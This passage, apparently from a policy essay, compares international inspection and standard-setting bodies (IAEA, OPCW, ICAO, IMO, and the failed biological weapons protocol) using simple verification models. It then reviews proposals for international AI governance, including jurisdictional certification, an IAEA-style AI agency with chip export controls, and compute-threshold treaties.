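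The extra year did not produce agreement. In March 2026 the United States asked the IMO to stop considering the framework, according to the National Law Review's *IMO Net-Zero Framework* (2026). The committee continued considering it that spring but invited governments to propose changes. By November, several delegations were arguing that compulsory payments fall outside the relevant part of MARPOL, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026). BIMCO says the IMO's lawyers had advised that the treaty's parties could include such payments. The objection resembles one from the 1950s, when governments threatened to leave if the organisation took up economic matters.

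At the committee's meeting in the first week of December 2026, governments approved a weaker outline as a basis for further talks in April 2027 instead of voting on whether to adopt the framework. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) explains that the outline reopens the emissions targets and would let companies invest in clean shipping projects, and perhaps earn a return on them, instead of paying into the fund. The rules could now take effect in 2029 at the earliest, two years later than planned. Governments could still adopt the original framework, but Schuler (2026), in *IMO Net-Zero Framework Faces Major Overhaul as Climate Talks Stall Again*, thinks this is increasingly unlikely.

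The shipping industry did not cause this failure. Before the December meeting, 107 shipping organisations urged governments to agree on a workable global framework, because they feared that each region would otherwise write its own rules. The EU already limits the greenhouse gas emissions of the fuel used by large ships that call at its ports, whatever flag they fly, and has done so since 2025.

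## Which conditions allowed each kind of body to form?

Aviation's common radio frequencies solve a coordination problem, so no airline gains by ignoring them. Oily discharges from tankers pose a collaboration problem, in which all gain if everyone shows restraint, but each gains more by cheating while the others comply. Governments can solve a coordination problem by agreeing on a text, but to solve a collaboration problem they also have to detect cheating and remove the gain from it.

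### How much detection does a deal need?

According to the political scientist Xinyuan Dai, the repeated prisoner's dilemma has largely shaped research on international institutions since the mid-1980s. In this simple model, two players repeatedly face the same temptation to cheat, and each can later punish the other for cheating now. A small numerical example shows when inspection is enough.

Suppose two rival governments agree not to build a certain weapon. Each gets 3 in a year when both hold back and 1 in a year when both build. A government that builds while the other holds back gets T for that year. Both value a payoff next year at 90% of the same payoff today (a discount factor of 0.9). Inspectors catch a cheating government with probability p each year, and once they do, both governments build every year from then on.

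Permanent restraint is worth 3 + 2.7 + 2.43 and so on, which adds up to 30. Permanent building is worth 10. A government that cheats gets T now, and next year it either faces the future worth 10 or, if nobody has noticed, goes on cheating. Its total, V, therefore satisfies

V = T + 0.9 × [10p + (1 − p)V]

which gives V = (T + 9p) / (0.1 + 0.9p). Restraint holds if V is no more than 30, and that works out as

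3 + 27p ≥ T + 9p, or p ≥ (T − 3) / 18

| Payoff from a year of cheating alone (T) | Yearly chance of detection needed |
|---|---|
| 3 or less | None |
| 5 | 11% |
| 12 | 50% |
| 20 | 94% |
| More than 21 | No inspection is enough |

The top row is the coordination problem, in which no party needs to monitor another. In the bottom row, even certain detection would not deter cheating, because a party that cheats gains more before it is caught than it loses afterward. The loss is at most 18, which is the difference in value between a future of restraint and a future of building, discounted by one year.

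The result also depends on how much governments care about the future. If the discount factor is 0.5 instead of 0.9, as it might be for a regime that expects to fall soon, detection must already be certain at a temptation of 5.

These payoffs are invented, but they help to explain why some real inspectorates can get by with few inspections. The OPCW visits each industrial plant perhaps once every 25 years, or 4% of plants a year. If those visits were the only way to catch a cheat, and every visit to a guilty plant exposed it, the deal would hold only if the payoff from cheating were no more than about 3.7, compared with 3 for restraint. Intelligence services add to the chance of detection. Even so, such a low rate would be reckless for a weapon that the great powers badly wanted. It suits chemical weapons because those powers had largely stopped wanting them.

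The game also assumes that detection ends restraint, which is doubtful. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, complains that Washington usually hesitates to act on violations and keeps to an agreement long after its opponents have stopped. If governments react to only half of the violations that inspectors find, inspectors who catch every violation deter no better than inspectors who catch half but always get a reaction, and the largest temptation the deal can survive falls from 21 to 12. The long delays over Iran, North Korea and Syria suggest that this worry is realistic.

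But governments have a good reason to hesitate. Suppose that inspectors also raise a false alarm in 5% of years, the rate in the earlier example of nuclear accounting, and that every alarm ends the deal. Permanent restraint is then worth about 24 instead of 30, because a false alarm eventually ends the deal. Taking time to check each alarm protects the deal from such mistakes, but the delay also gives a guilty government more time.

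### Access conditions as another route

Governments can also deter cheating by shutting the cheat out of something it needs. Suppose a government loses a market worth 1 a year when inspectors catch it, so it gets 0 a year afterwards instead of 1. Deterring cheating when the temptation is 20 then requires a detection rate of 63% instead of 94%, and the deal can hold at temptations of up to 30.

Making access to airspace, ports or trade conditional on meeting a standard can also reduce the need for an international inspector. French officials can refuse entry to a substandard aircraft, and port officials in Rotterdam can detain a ship, without anyone's permission and using evidence available on the spot. In the chemical treaty, trade restrictions gave governments a reason to join as well as to comply.

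The four bodies have already run into the limits of this route. Exclusion hardly hurts a country that doesn't need the market, as Indonesia's airlines showed. It also harms the country that imposes it, which loses flights or suppliers, so a powerful target can threaten to retaliate, as China and the United States did over Europe's carbon charge on airlines. And if a group must agree unanimously on whom or what to exclude, one member can block the decision. Wasil and colleagues describe the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which governments coordinate their export controls on arms and dual-use goods by consensus. Russia, a member, has impeded updates to the control lists, and other members have had to impose new controls outside the group.

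### Why inspection can cost more than it reveals

In the game, governments could raise p by admitting more inspectors. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is often too dangerous, because an inspector who learns whether a state is cheating may also learn how to defeat it. This is their main explanation for why governments so rarely agree to limit their weapons, even though governments spent about $2.7 trillion on their militaries in 2016 and could in principle reach the same balance of power for less.

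In their model, one government may arm and another may watch it. Arming costs k and succeeds in any period with probability λ. If it has not yet succeeded, the watching government notices the attempt with probability τ. A deal saves both sides the cost of arming or war, and this saving, S, is the most that the watching government can offer as a reward for restraint. Let G be what new weapons would gain the cheat, compared with its position after punishment, and δ the discount factor. The cheat stays honest if

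δ × [λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ δ × λ × G − k

The left side is the reward the cheat would forfeit, multiplied by the chance that its rival finds out, either because the weapons appear or because someone notices the work in time. The right side is the expected gain from arming, minus its cost. Better monitoring raises τ, which makes the left side larger. Coe and Vaynman call the minimum level of monitoring the transparency requirement.

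They add that monitoring must not reveal too much, because it also improves the watching government's prospects in a war. Beyond some level of access, that government would do better to attack or build up its own forces than to keep the bargain. Suppose a deal needs inspectors who catch 60% of violations, but any access that catches more than 40% would expose the weak points of the inspected country's army. In that case, negotiating over access won't produce an agreement.

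Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed nothing of military use, a deal would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat. This seems to contradict the simple game because the two models differ in what a cheater gains before anyone reacts. In the game, the cheater collects T for a full year while its rival holds back. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a rival with perfect monitoring sees the arming begin and responds exactly as it would have without a deal, so the cheater gets no head start. Inspection therefore fails at temptations above 21 only where a government can seize a large advantage before others can respond.

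Coe and Vaynman's historical evidence comes from arms races that account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit battleships without inspections, because a spy or a newspaper would almost certainly notice one under construction. They reached no agreement on armies and air forces. Factories could switch from civilian to military aircraft, so France insisted on inspectors. Britain refused, largely because inspectors would have discovered how low its military stocks were, and France might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

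During the Cold War, the superpowers failed to agree on a freeze in 1964 but reached an agreement in the next round of strategic arms talks, after satellites had made missile silos easier to count. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles was harder to verify, because mobile launchers could be hidden from satellites. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. It later proposed opening one production plant to inspectors, with a sensor that could distinguish a banned missile from a permitted one without revealing how the permitted one worked.

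Iraq in the 1990s is Coe and Vaynman's most striking case. Inspectors wanted to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces and question his Special Security Office, which had hidden weapons programmes. The same office guarded his life, at a time when the CIA had penetrated inspection teams and was supporting plots against him. Iraq mostly obstructed visits to such sites, and American officials took this as a sign of guilt. Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this conflict between transparency and security, Iraq would have accepted full inspection and there would have been no war in 2003. It is plausible that Iraq would have accepted inspection, but doubtful that this would have prevented the war, because the invasion went ahead even after inspectors with wider powers had found no revived nuclear programme.

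According to the theory, a neutral international inspectorate, unlike a rival's inspectors, can see everything and report only whether the state is complying. This solves the problem if both sides trust the inspectorate, but the inspected government may suspect that it includes spies, and the other government may suspect that the inspectors would hide a violation. Coe and Vaynman also expect deals to become easier as sensors improve, and to be easier between countries whose societies are already open.

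### Two features of dual-use technology

Nearly every technology with military uses also has civilian ones, so "dual use" alone cannot explain why governments have inspected reactors but not satellites. In 2023, Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, split dual use into two variables. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian activity. It depends on what the technology looks like, how people develop and deploy it, and how fast they can convert it from one use to the other. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology.

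When a technology has low distinguishability, inspectors have to look more closely, and if it is also highly integrated, a close look reveals more secrets unrelated to the agreement. Vaynman and Volpe scored 24 military technologies on both variables, some in more than one period, and compared the scores with the record of negotiations.

| | Narrow range of uses | Wide range of uses |
|---|---|---|
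| **Easy to tell military from civilian** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: agreements meet few technical obstacles | Warships: governments rely on their own intelligence or restrict where inspectors go |
| **Hard to tell military from civilian** | Nuclear material: agreements are possible, with intrusive inspections | Satellites since about 1970, cyber weapons, modern biotechnology: no agreement with effective verification |

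Nuclear technology is in the second row because the same enrichment plant can make reactor fuel or material for a bomb. Governments could still accept inspectors, because inspecting a reactor reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft. Chemical weapons had few military uses by the 1990s, but civilian industry used related chemicals widely. This helps to explain why chemical companies cared so much about trade secrets, while armies worried mainly about challenge inspections of their bases.

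Talks between the United States and the Soviet Union on anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989, although both governments saw that an arms race in space was dangerous. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. Soviet negotiators kept asking to include the American Space Shuttle, and the Americans struggled to find a way to prove it was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections close enough to settle such questions would reveal too much.

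This refinement is useful, but the scores involve judgement, and Vaynman and Volpe assigned them after the outcomes were known. Only five of the cases combine wide use with low distinguishability. The pattern is a good reason to expect trouble with a technology of this kind, but it is weak evidence that no agreement could work.

### Do treaties need punishment?

The argument so far has assumed that governments cheat when they expect to gain from it. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, assume instead that governments generally tend to keep their treaties. They admit that this can't be proved or disproved, because there is no sensible way to count compliance. For example, Iraq invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, and it is unclear how to count that record.

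They argue that the assumption is plausible all the same. Officials have no time to recalculate every year whether each rule still serves their country's interests, so they follow it. Governments also negotiate treaties to suit their interests before signing them. When governments fail to comply, the usual causes are unclear wording, a shortage of money or skilled staff, or a change in circumstances. Advice, technical help and openness do more good in these cases than sanctions, which are expensive, hard to organise and rarely used.

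Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance is generally high but reject the lesson others draw from it. They imagine a school board member who finds that an orchestra that lost three-quarters of its rehearsals plays as few wrong notes as its rival. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, overlooking the possibility that the orchestra has switched to easier pieces. Governments likewise choose treaties they can keep. The important measure is a treaty's depth, meaning how far it makes governments depart from what they would have done anyway.

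In their numerical example, two countries start with tariffs of 100% and have a discount factor of 0.95. A promise to cut tariffs by 5% holds if cheating brings two periods of retaliation. With permanent retaliation, the largest cut that holds is about 37%. With a deeper cut, the gain from cheating outweighs any future punishment, as it did in the game when the payoff was above 21. Chayes and Chayes themselves give an example of shallow success. Members of the whaling convention fully obeyed their quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high.

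Evidence from the four bodies gives each side some support. Many governments that failed aviation audits lacked inspectors or money and had asked for help, as Chayes and Chayes would expect. But a lack of advice does not explain why North Korea and Syria hid their nuclear programmes. The tanker rules are harder to place, because owners obeyed the expensive equipment rule and broke the cheap discharge limits. Depth alone therefore does not predict cheating. But the equipment rule, the deeper of the two, also had stronger enforcement, which fits Downs and colleagues' argument well.

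Punishment can matter even where a treaty does not mention it. Citing Downs and colleagues, Dai notes that some American and Soviet arms agreements had no formal enforcement clauses, but the expectation that either side would retaliate against a dramatic breach helped keep the other in line. Downs and colleagues therefore have the better case where cheating is tempting. Where governments want to comply but cannot, threats achieve little until someone has trained the inspectors, so a state audit backed by technical help suits them. Deliberate concealment calls for an inspectorate with a right of entry.

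### The biological weapons protocol

Governments tried to create a third weapons inspectorate, for biology, and failed. The failure is informative because the effort resembled the successful chemical one in many ways. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. The United States had already renounced its own biological weapons in 1969. The treaty has no inspectors, and a member that suspects another can do little more than consult it or complain to the Security Council.

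The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, but the ban had no verification and did not stop it from running a secret weapons programme called Biopreparat from 1973. According to Wasil and colleagues, the programme employed more than 50,000 people and stockpiled anthrax and smallpox, some of it prepared for delivery by intercontinental missile. Western governments learned its scale only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989.

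Members tried to repair the treaty. From 1987 they exchanged yearly reports on laboratories, disease outbreaks and vaccine plants, and in 1991 they asked a group of experts to study verification. Negotiators then spent years on a protocol that would have added compulsory declarations, visits to declared sites, investigations of suspected violations and an organisation to run them. The chairman had a compromise text ready by spring 2001, but the United States rejected it in July, and the negotiations had collapsed by the end of the year.

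The Americans gave two reasons that appear to conflict. Their ambassador, Donald Mahley, said that the measures would "still permit a potential proliferator to conceal significant efforts in legitimately undeclared facilities". The United States also feared that the measures would expose companies' confidential information. If both were right, the protocol was too weak to detect cheating and already too intrusive for honest companies. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, transparency required more access than security and commerce allowed.

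This gap is unusually wide in biology. Nuclear inspectors look for material that a state has to produce slowly in large plants. A biological programme can grow a new stock from a vial within days or weeks, using fermenters that also make vaccines, and its staff can sterilise the equipment before a visit. Chemical inspectors can search for a substance that should not be in the plant, but at a drug company the microbe in the tank may itself be the most closely guarded trade secret, and a sample could reveal it. American drug makers, unlike the chemical companies, opposed routine visits.

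Politics could instead explain why the United States rejected the biological protocol. The administration of George W. Bush, which took office in January 2001, also rejected the Kyoto climate protocol that year and announced that it would leave the treaty limiting missile defences. European governments still wanted a biological protocol. Another American president might have signed one, but hidden laboratories would have been no easier to find, so Mahley's objection would have remained.

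Fear of biological attack was not enough to produce an agreement on verifying the Biological Weapons Convention. In the autumn of 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States, and the talks still failed. By 2024 the convention had 187 members, but its support unit had only three full-time staff.

### Five conditions compared

The table compares the four bodies with the failed protocol. The entries under "IAEA" refer to its inspections, not its advice on reactor safety.

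| Condition | IAEA | OPCW | ICAO | IMO | Biological protocol (failed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few actors | Yes: a handful of suppliers, and five states with weapons by 1968 | Few large stockpiles, but thousands of plants | No: 52 nations at the founding conference | Partly: a few countries dominated shipping | No: relevant laboratories in most countries |
| Shared commercial interest | Mixed: suppliers wanted exports, inspected firms feared spying | Yes: trade associations backed the treaty | Yes: international flights need common rules | Yes on safety, no on business practices | Weak: American drug makers opposed routine visits |
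| Detectable materials or equipment | Yes in declared plants, much less elsewhere | Partly: distinctive traces, but too many plants to visit often | Yes: aircraft, licences and ministries are open to view | Yes for ships in port, no for discharges at sea | No: small, quick to grow and easy to destroy |
| Great-power agreement | From the 1960s | From 1989–90 | No: the Soviet Union stayed out until 1970 | Enough for safety rules, not for a carbon price | No: the United States refused |
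| Accepted danger | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A condition looks necessary if every successful attempt had it, and sufficient if every attempt that had it succeeded. By these tests, a danger that governments recognize may be necessary but is far from sufficient. Governments feared biological weapons, anti-satellite weapons and the atomic bombs of 1946, but failed at the time to agree on inspection for any of them. Fear does seem to widen what governments will discuss. Hatz cites Zaidi and Dafoe's finding that between 1944 and 1951 governments seriously considered proposals for nuclear control that would normally have looked naive or extreme.

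Agreement among the great powers looks necessary for a worldwide weapons inspectorate. The IAEA opened in 1957 without much such agreement, but stayed a minor inspectorate until Washington and Moscow both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020) argues more broadly that the superpowers feared challenges to their dominance could lead to war between them, and jointly used arms control against those challenges. *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* (Weisiger, 2024) likewise puts why adversaries negotiate at all before the technical problem of verification, which gets most of the attention.

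The anti-satellite talks show that great-power interest alone is not enough to create an inspectorate. Both superpowers negotiated repeatedly, but they could not find a form of inspection that revealed enough about a spacecraft without revealing too much. An inspectorate therefore also seems to need something its staff can recognise without exposing too many secrets. It does not have to detect well everywhere. Nuclear inspectors began with declared plants, and chemical inspectors still visit few factories in any year.

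A small number of actors helps, but neither inspectorate depended on it throughout. The OPCW covers thousands of plants in 193 member states. The Baruch Plan failed even though only one country had the bomb. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons had only two members, yet Russia stopped inspections under it in August 2022 and suspended its participation the following February, citing Western support for Ukraine.

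Shared commercial interest comes closest to being a necessary condition for forming a standard-setting body, and it also set the limits of what these bodies were allowed to do. Governments did not give ICAO control over air routes or let the shipping organisation handle commercial questions. Industry support is less essential to an inspectorate. West Germany and Japan accepted nuclear inspection although their firms disliked it. The chemical industry's support made it much easier for the United States to ratify the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the superpowers had already agreed on the main bargain.

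Standard-setting bodies can start without a great power, as ICAO did without the Soviet Union, as long as the other members still benefit. They have more difficulty when they adopt an expensive rule that a great power actively opposes. The dispute over the Net-Zero Framework is a collaboration problem inside an organisation that governments created mainly to set safety and technical rules.

### How far four cases can carry the argument

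Five conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 32 ways. Four bodies can cover at most four of these combinations, and the failures discussed here add only a few more. Nobody can observe, for example, what would have happened to a biological inspectorate if the drug industry had been enthusiastic about it and the American president had been the same.

Coincidence is a serious problem with so few cases, especially for the inspection agencies. Suppose five conditions have no influence, and each is independently present in half of all negotiations. There is a one in four chance that a given condition is present for both the IAEA and the OPCW, and a 76% chance that at least one of the five is. A researcher who starts with a list of plausible conditions and two successful agencies will therefore usually find one that looks necessary.

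The cases are not independent either. Wasil and colleagues note that the OPCW took the IAEA as its model. Chemical negotiators therefore began with a working example, staff rules and decades of mistakes to learn from, which may have made the OPCW easier to create. Similarly, ICAO had been running for almost a year when governments adopted the shipping convention in 1948.

Another difficulty is that these bodies often got their important powers long after they opened. The IAEA got general inspection powers after about fourteen years and ICAO got compulsory audits after half a century, while the shipping organisation took even longer. The conditions for founding an organisation can therefore differ from the conditions for letting it check anyone. Founding ICAO took little more than a shared wish for safe flights, whereas its audits followed American pressure on weak regulators.

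Some of the conditions may also be results of the institutions they are supposed to explain. Airlines' common interest in worldwide rules grew with the traffic those rules made possible. Nuclear material looks highly detectable today partly because governments paid inspectors and laboratories for decades to improve detection. Inspectors began to use environmental swabs routinely only in the 1990s, for example. Someone assessing nuclear technology in 1957, with the methods then available, might reasonably have concluded that inspectors could not control it.

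## What has been proposed for AI on each model?

*International AI Institutions* reviews 49 proposals for new international AI bodies. The most developed proposals differ over whether international officials should check governments' AI rules or inspect the data centres where companies train their models.

### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) sets out the fullest design on the standards side. It proposes jurisdictional certification, in which an International AI Organization (IAIO) would certify a country's regulation of AI, not its companies or models, and other countries would restrict trade with those not certified. The IAIO borrows from ICAO, the IMO and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering and publicly lists countries that apply them badly.

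The scheme has five steps.

1. Countries with advanced AI industries set up national regulators and help other countries to do the same.
2. The IAIO works with these regulators and with companies to write minimum standards.
3. IAIO officials check whether a country has put the standards into law and is able to enforce them. This is a state audit like ICAO's, with a test of results modelled on FATF's.
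4. Certified countries ban imports of products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They also stop exporting specialised chips and other AI inputs to those countries.
5. In the stronger version, a country must write both restrictions into its own law before the IAIO will certify it.

Trager and colleagues sketch what the standards might require. A developer would need a licence to train a model with more than about 10²⁴ operations, and would tell the regulator beforehand what data, methods and hardware it planned to use. The 100-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, which takes 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train, would need a licence. AI companies above a certain size would need a separate licence, for which they would have to show that their systems were secure. Data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would need a licence too. A licensed data centre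 could not rent computing power to an unlicensed company, and it would have to account for every advanced chip it bought.

Small countries could ask the IAIO to monitor their companies, leaving only the penalties to the national government. Trager and colleagues quote a remark by Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, who compared its inspectors to a lift inspection company. A notice that the owner had inspected the lift might be less credible than one from such a company. ICAO provides a precedent for helping weak regulators. After it audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there with ICAO staff to train officials.

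The fifth step addresses a familiar weakness of sanctions. Each government wants others to bear the burden of punishing a violator, so often nobody does. If the trade ban is already in every member's law, enforcement is the default, and members have to organise to avoid it. Harack (2024), in *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification*, adds that the scheme would not need a treaty, since each country can pass its own trade laws.

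Its strength would depend on which countries belong. Suppose five countries account for 40%, 25%, 15%, 10% and 10% of the world market for AI products, and each will adopt the standards only if doing so keeps its access to foreign markets that make up at least 30% of the world total. With all five inside, each has access to at least 60%, and all stay. If the largest leaves, the next largest still has access to 35% by staying, and the others to more. But if the two largest leave, none of the remaining three has access to more than 25%, and the scheme collapses. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the departure of a few key markets could lead others to leave in turn.

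Supporters of trade penalties cite Steven Hoffman and colleagues' finding that treaties with trade or financial enforcement are the most likely to achieve their aims. But governments may agree to trade penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to keep, which would make the penalties look more effective than they are.

The import ban is the weakest part of the design. French officials can see which aircraft has landed in Paris, but a customs officer can't tell whether a carmaker used a model from an uncertified country to design a brake. Trager and colleagues concede that software is harder to control than physical goods and that the rules for controlling trade would have to develop further. The export ban looks more workable because chips are physical goods.

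Leaving inspection to national regulators protects trade secrets. Trager and colleagues expect that if an international body inspected the most advanced companies, the companies' methods would probably leak. But national inspection would also make the IAIO depend on American and Chinese regulators to be strict with their own leading companies. Aviation has the same weakness, as other countries found when they accepted the American certificate for the Boeing 737 MAX.

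The scheme leaves out AI that governments build for their armed forces or intelligence services because such systems will need separate rules, according to Trager, Kreps and Harack in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*. Excluding them makes the IAIO easier to found, but it leaves a gap if a government takes over a company's most dangerous project.

### Inspectors, and a treaty that withholds chips

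In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), the researcher Haydn Belfield draws on the nuclear model to propose an International AI Agency with three tasks: developing common safeguards for frontier AI, monitoring whether countries and companies follow them, and spreading the technology's benefits. Members of a second institution, the Secure Chips Agreement, would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant. A country could regain access by returning to compliance. The export rule follows Article III of the NPT, which restricts nuclear exports to countries without IAEA safeguards.

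Belfield thinks the threat would work because chips go out of date within a few years, so a country could not stockpile enough to stay competitive. He also points out that the companies at the critical stages of the supply chain are concentrated in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. A chip registry could begin with reports from only six companies. It would not affect ordinary computing, since he and his co-authors estimated that advanced AI chips make up fewer than one in 400,000 chips.

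This sanction has an advantage over the IAEA's because, after a finding of non-compliance, the exporting countries could act without waiting for the Security Council.

The agency would get its powers in stages. National AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models, would first evaluate new systems and share the results. Governments would then agree on common safeguards at international summits. The agency would begin by checking whether companies had followed their published policies, and would later monitor chips remotely. In the last stage, inspectors would visit only the largest data centres, where they might examine randomly chosen chips for signs that someone had tampered with the monitoring equipment. The design therefore borrows managed access from the chemical treaty, although Belfield does not use the term.

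Belfield thinks the members would probably be the United States and its allies, without China. He lists three obstacles to Chinese membership: general antagonism between China and the United States, China's objections to the existing chip controls, and Western fears of espionage. The parallel with the NPT does not hold here, because the superpowers used that treaty to restrain third countries, while Belfield's version would leave one of the two leading AI powers outside and subject to the sanction. China would see it much as the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan.

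Belfield replies that existing American controls already cut China off from the most advanced chips, and that his agreement would give it a way to regain access. He has a point, but a country that expects to remain excluded has good reason to build its own chip industry, smuggle chips or find ways to train models with less computing power, all of which Belfield lists as risks. Each would also weaken the sanction for every other country.

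Belfield's agency would also need broader powers than the IAEA has. He describes the IAEA as monitoring whether nuclear plants meet agreed standards of safety and security, but its inspectors look only for missing or undeclared material. Judging whether a company developed a model safely is much harder than counting fuel assemblies.

### Treaties against superintelligence

Other proposals, several of them described in *International AI Institutions*, would have an international body decide whether a project may go ahead. The campaign group PauseAI wants to require an agency's approval for every training run above a certain size and every release of a new system. Guest proposes common training standards, which an agency would verify through site visits and features built into chips. Chesterman would draw a "red line" at systems that pose a real risk of being impossible to control or contain.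 The Elders, a group of former world leaders, have called on governments to ask the UN's International Law Commission to draft a treaty for a new AI safety agency.

Some proposed bodies would have extraordinary powers. Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy want a watchdog with legal authority to intercept and stop unlawful attempts to build artificial general intelligence. Nindler's enforcement agency would write safety rules under a treaty and could, in extreme cases, rely on military force authorised by the Security Council. Turchin and colleagues accept that their control agency would amount to a world government for AI. These plans are closer to the Baruch Plan, under which no country could veto penalties, than to the IAEA that was eventually created.

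A practical advantage of a ban over a safety standard is that inspectors would only have to establish whether someone had trained a model above the limit, not whether the model was safe. Requiring equipment on tankers worked partly because officials had something similarly simple to check.

But the limit would have to keep changing. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years, so a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $100,000 in six years, and thousands of organisations could afford it. Part of the fall comes from better methods that need fewer operations, so a cap meant to keep a dangerous ability out of reach has to come down. Belfield's threshold, currently about 10²⁶ operations, would instead go up over time, because he wants to regulate only the few companies at the frontier.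 A treaty that confused the two kinds of threshold would either burden harmless projects or miss dangerous ones.

### One organisation for several jobs

Ho and colleagues propose an Advanced AI Governance Organization that could combine the two models. It would set standards, help governments apply them, and possibly monitor compliance. How much it monitored would depend on its purpose. Standards and technical help might be enough if governments mainly wanted consistent rules so that companies could sell in many countries. But if governments feared that rivals would quietly relax their rules to get ahead, they would need evidence that others were complying.

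The options for monitoring range from self-reporting, as under the Paris climate agreement, to audits of governments and inspections of large data centres. Ho and colleagues warn that more intrusive monitoring makes agreement harder to reach. To persuade countries to join, they suggest making access to AI technology or computing power conditional on membership, or restricting imports from uncertified countries. These features could make the organisation resemble either of the other two designs. Ho and Trager each helped to write both papers, which may explain the overlap.

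The table compares the proposals by their powers.

| Proposal | Members | What officials check | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Organization (Trager and colleagues) | A few countries at first, with others drawn in by trade | National laws and regulators; companies at a government's request | Bans on trade in AI products and inputs |
| International AI Agency (Belfield) | Probably the United States and its allies | National rules and company policies, later data centres | Loss of advanced chips |
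| Enforcement agency (Nindler) | Parties to a treaty on safe AI | AI research and development | In extreme cases, force authorised by the Security Council |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization (Ho and colleagues) | Governments, perhaps with companies and other groups | National rules, possibly data centres | Possibly import restrictions or loss of access to AI and computing power |

The first two proposals are closer in practice than their models suggest. Belfield calls the difference between certifying countries and monitoring projects a spectrum. The IAIO might monitor companies on request and track chips, and Belfield's agency would begin by aligning national rules. They differ most on whether a government can keep international staff out of its leading companies and still be in good standing, which the IAIO would normally allow.

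A government that asks a combined organisation for help has to reveal where its regulation is weak, and it may stop asking if the same organisation can recommend sanctions. Neither paper discusses this drawback much. The IAEA has combined similar roles since 1957, but its safety advice and its inspections deal with different questions. For AI, both would concern how safely companies develop their models.

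### Would governments grant stronger powers later?

Many of these designs postpone the most difficult step. OpenAI's founders suggested starting with voluntary measures by companies, and Harack presents civilian rules as groundwork for governing military AI. The argument is that governments will accept common standards now and inspectors later, once they trust the system. That argument holds only if governments have a reason to change their minds and enough time to do so.

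Belfield offers three reasons. Tests of new models will produce evidence of danger, which may settle disagreements that now prevent action. Governments that regulate their own companies will not want to lose business to a "compute haven" with lax rules, so they will press for checks on others. And once access to chips depends on compliance, countries that import them will accept inspection to keep that access.

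The last reason is the strongest because it doesn't require anyone to become more trusting, but it applies to importers. The United States, whose companies design the leading chips, would largely control an export ban and so has much less to fear from one. China has no membership to lose if it stays outside. Belfield's sequence therefore better explains why the United Arab Emirates might one day admit inspectors to its data centres than why the United States or China would.

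The older bodies gained powers over time, but rarely because familiarity had made governments more trusting. Governments changed their minds because of events or outside pressure, such as the discovery of Iraq's secret programme or the American assessments of foreign aviation regulators. A standards body may be useful at such times, since it already has staff, definitions and a meeting place, but it can't create the events or pressure itself.

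Starting small can also set limits that are hard to remove later. Governments at the IMO still resist a charge on emissions, partly by arguing that it exceeds the relevant treaty's purpose. Similarly, Ho and colleagues note that a small group of like-minded countries can decide faster but may then find it harder to bring in others, who had no part in writing the rules.

History also does not show that starting with standards is faster. ICAO and the IMO, both standard-setting bodies, each took more than half a century to get compulsory audits, while the IAEA took fourteen years to get general inspections. The OPCW could inspect from the day it opened, but its treaty had also taken fourteen years to enter into force after the formal negotiating mandate.

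Belfield expected a new generation of frontier models every one to two years, so seven to fourteen generations would appear if inspections took fourteen years to become general. He accepts that his institutions "may take years or decades". Trager and colleagues are more ambitious, and want governments to agree on the IAIO's structure within six months of a summit. That timetable does not cover the standards themselves or any power to enter a data centre without the government's invitation.

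If a standards body can gain stronger powers only after a shock, nobody can plan when it will get them, and the shock could be the disaster that inspectors were supposed to prevent. If a crisis or policy change large enough to win governments over has a 10% chance of happening each year, the chance of at least one is 41% within five years and 77% within fourteen. The 10% is a guess, but even this fairly generous guess makes it more likely than not that a standards body would still lack inspectors after five years.

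Founders could shorten the wait for inspections by writing the rules at the start and having them take effect on a set date unless enough members objected, as amendments to shipping treaties do. Trager and colleagues apply the same principle to trade restrictions by making enforcement the default. Some governments might refuse to sign such a text, but founders would then know early that the later stages were unlikely to happen. Without such a commitment, starting with standards is worthwhile for what standards can do themselves, but it gives little reason to expect inspectors before the technology has changed several times.

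### Is it a mistake to choose by analogy?

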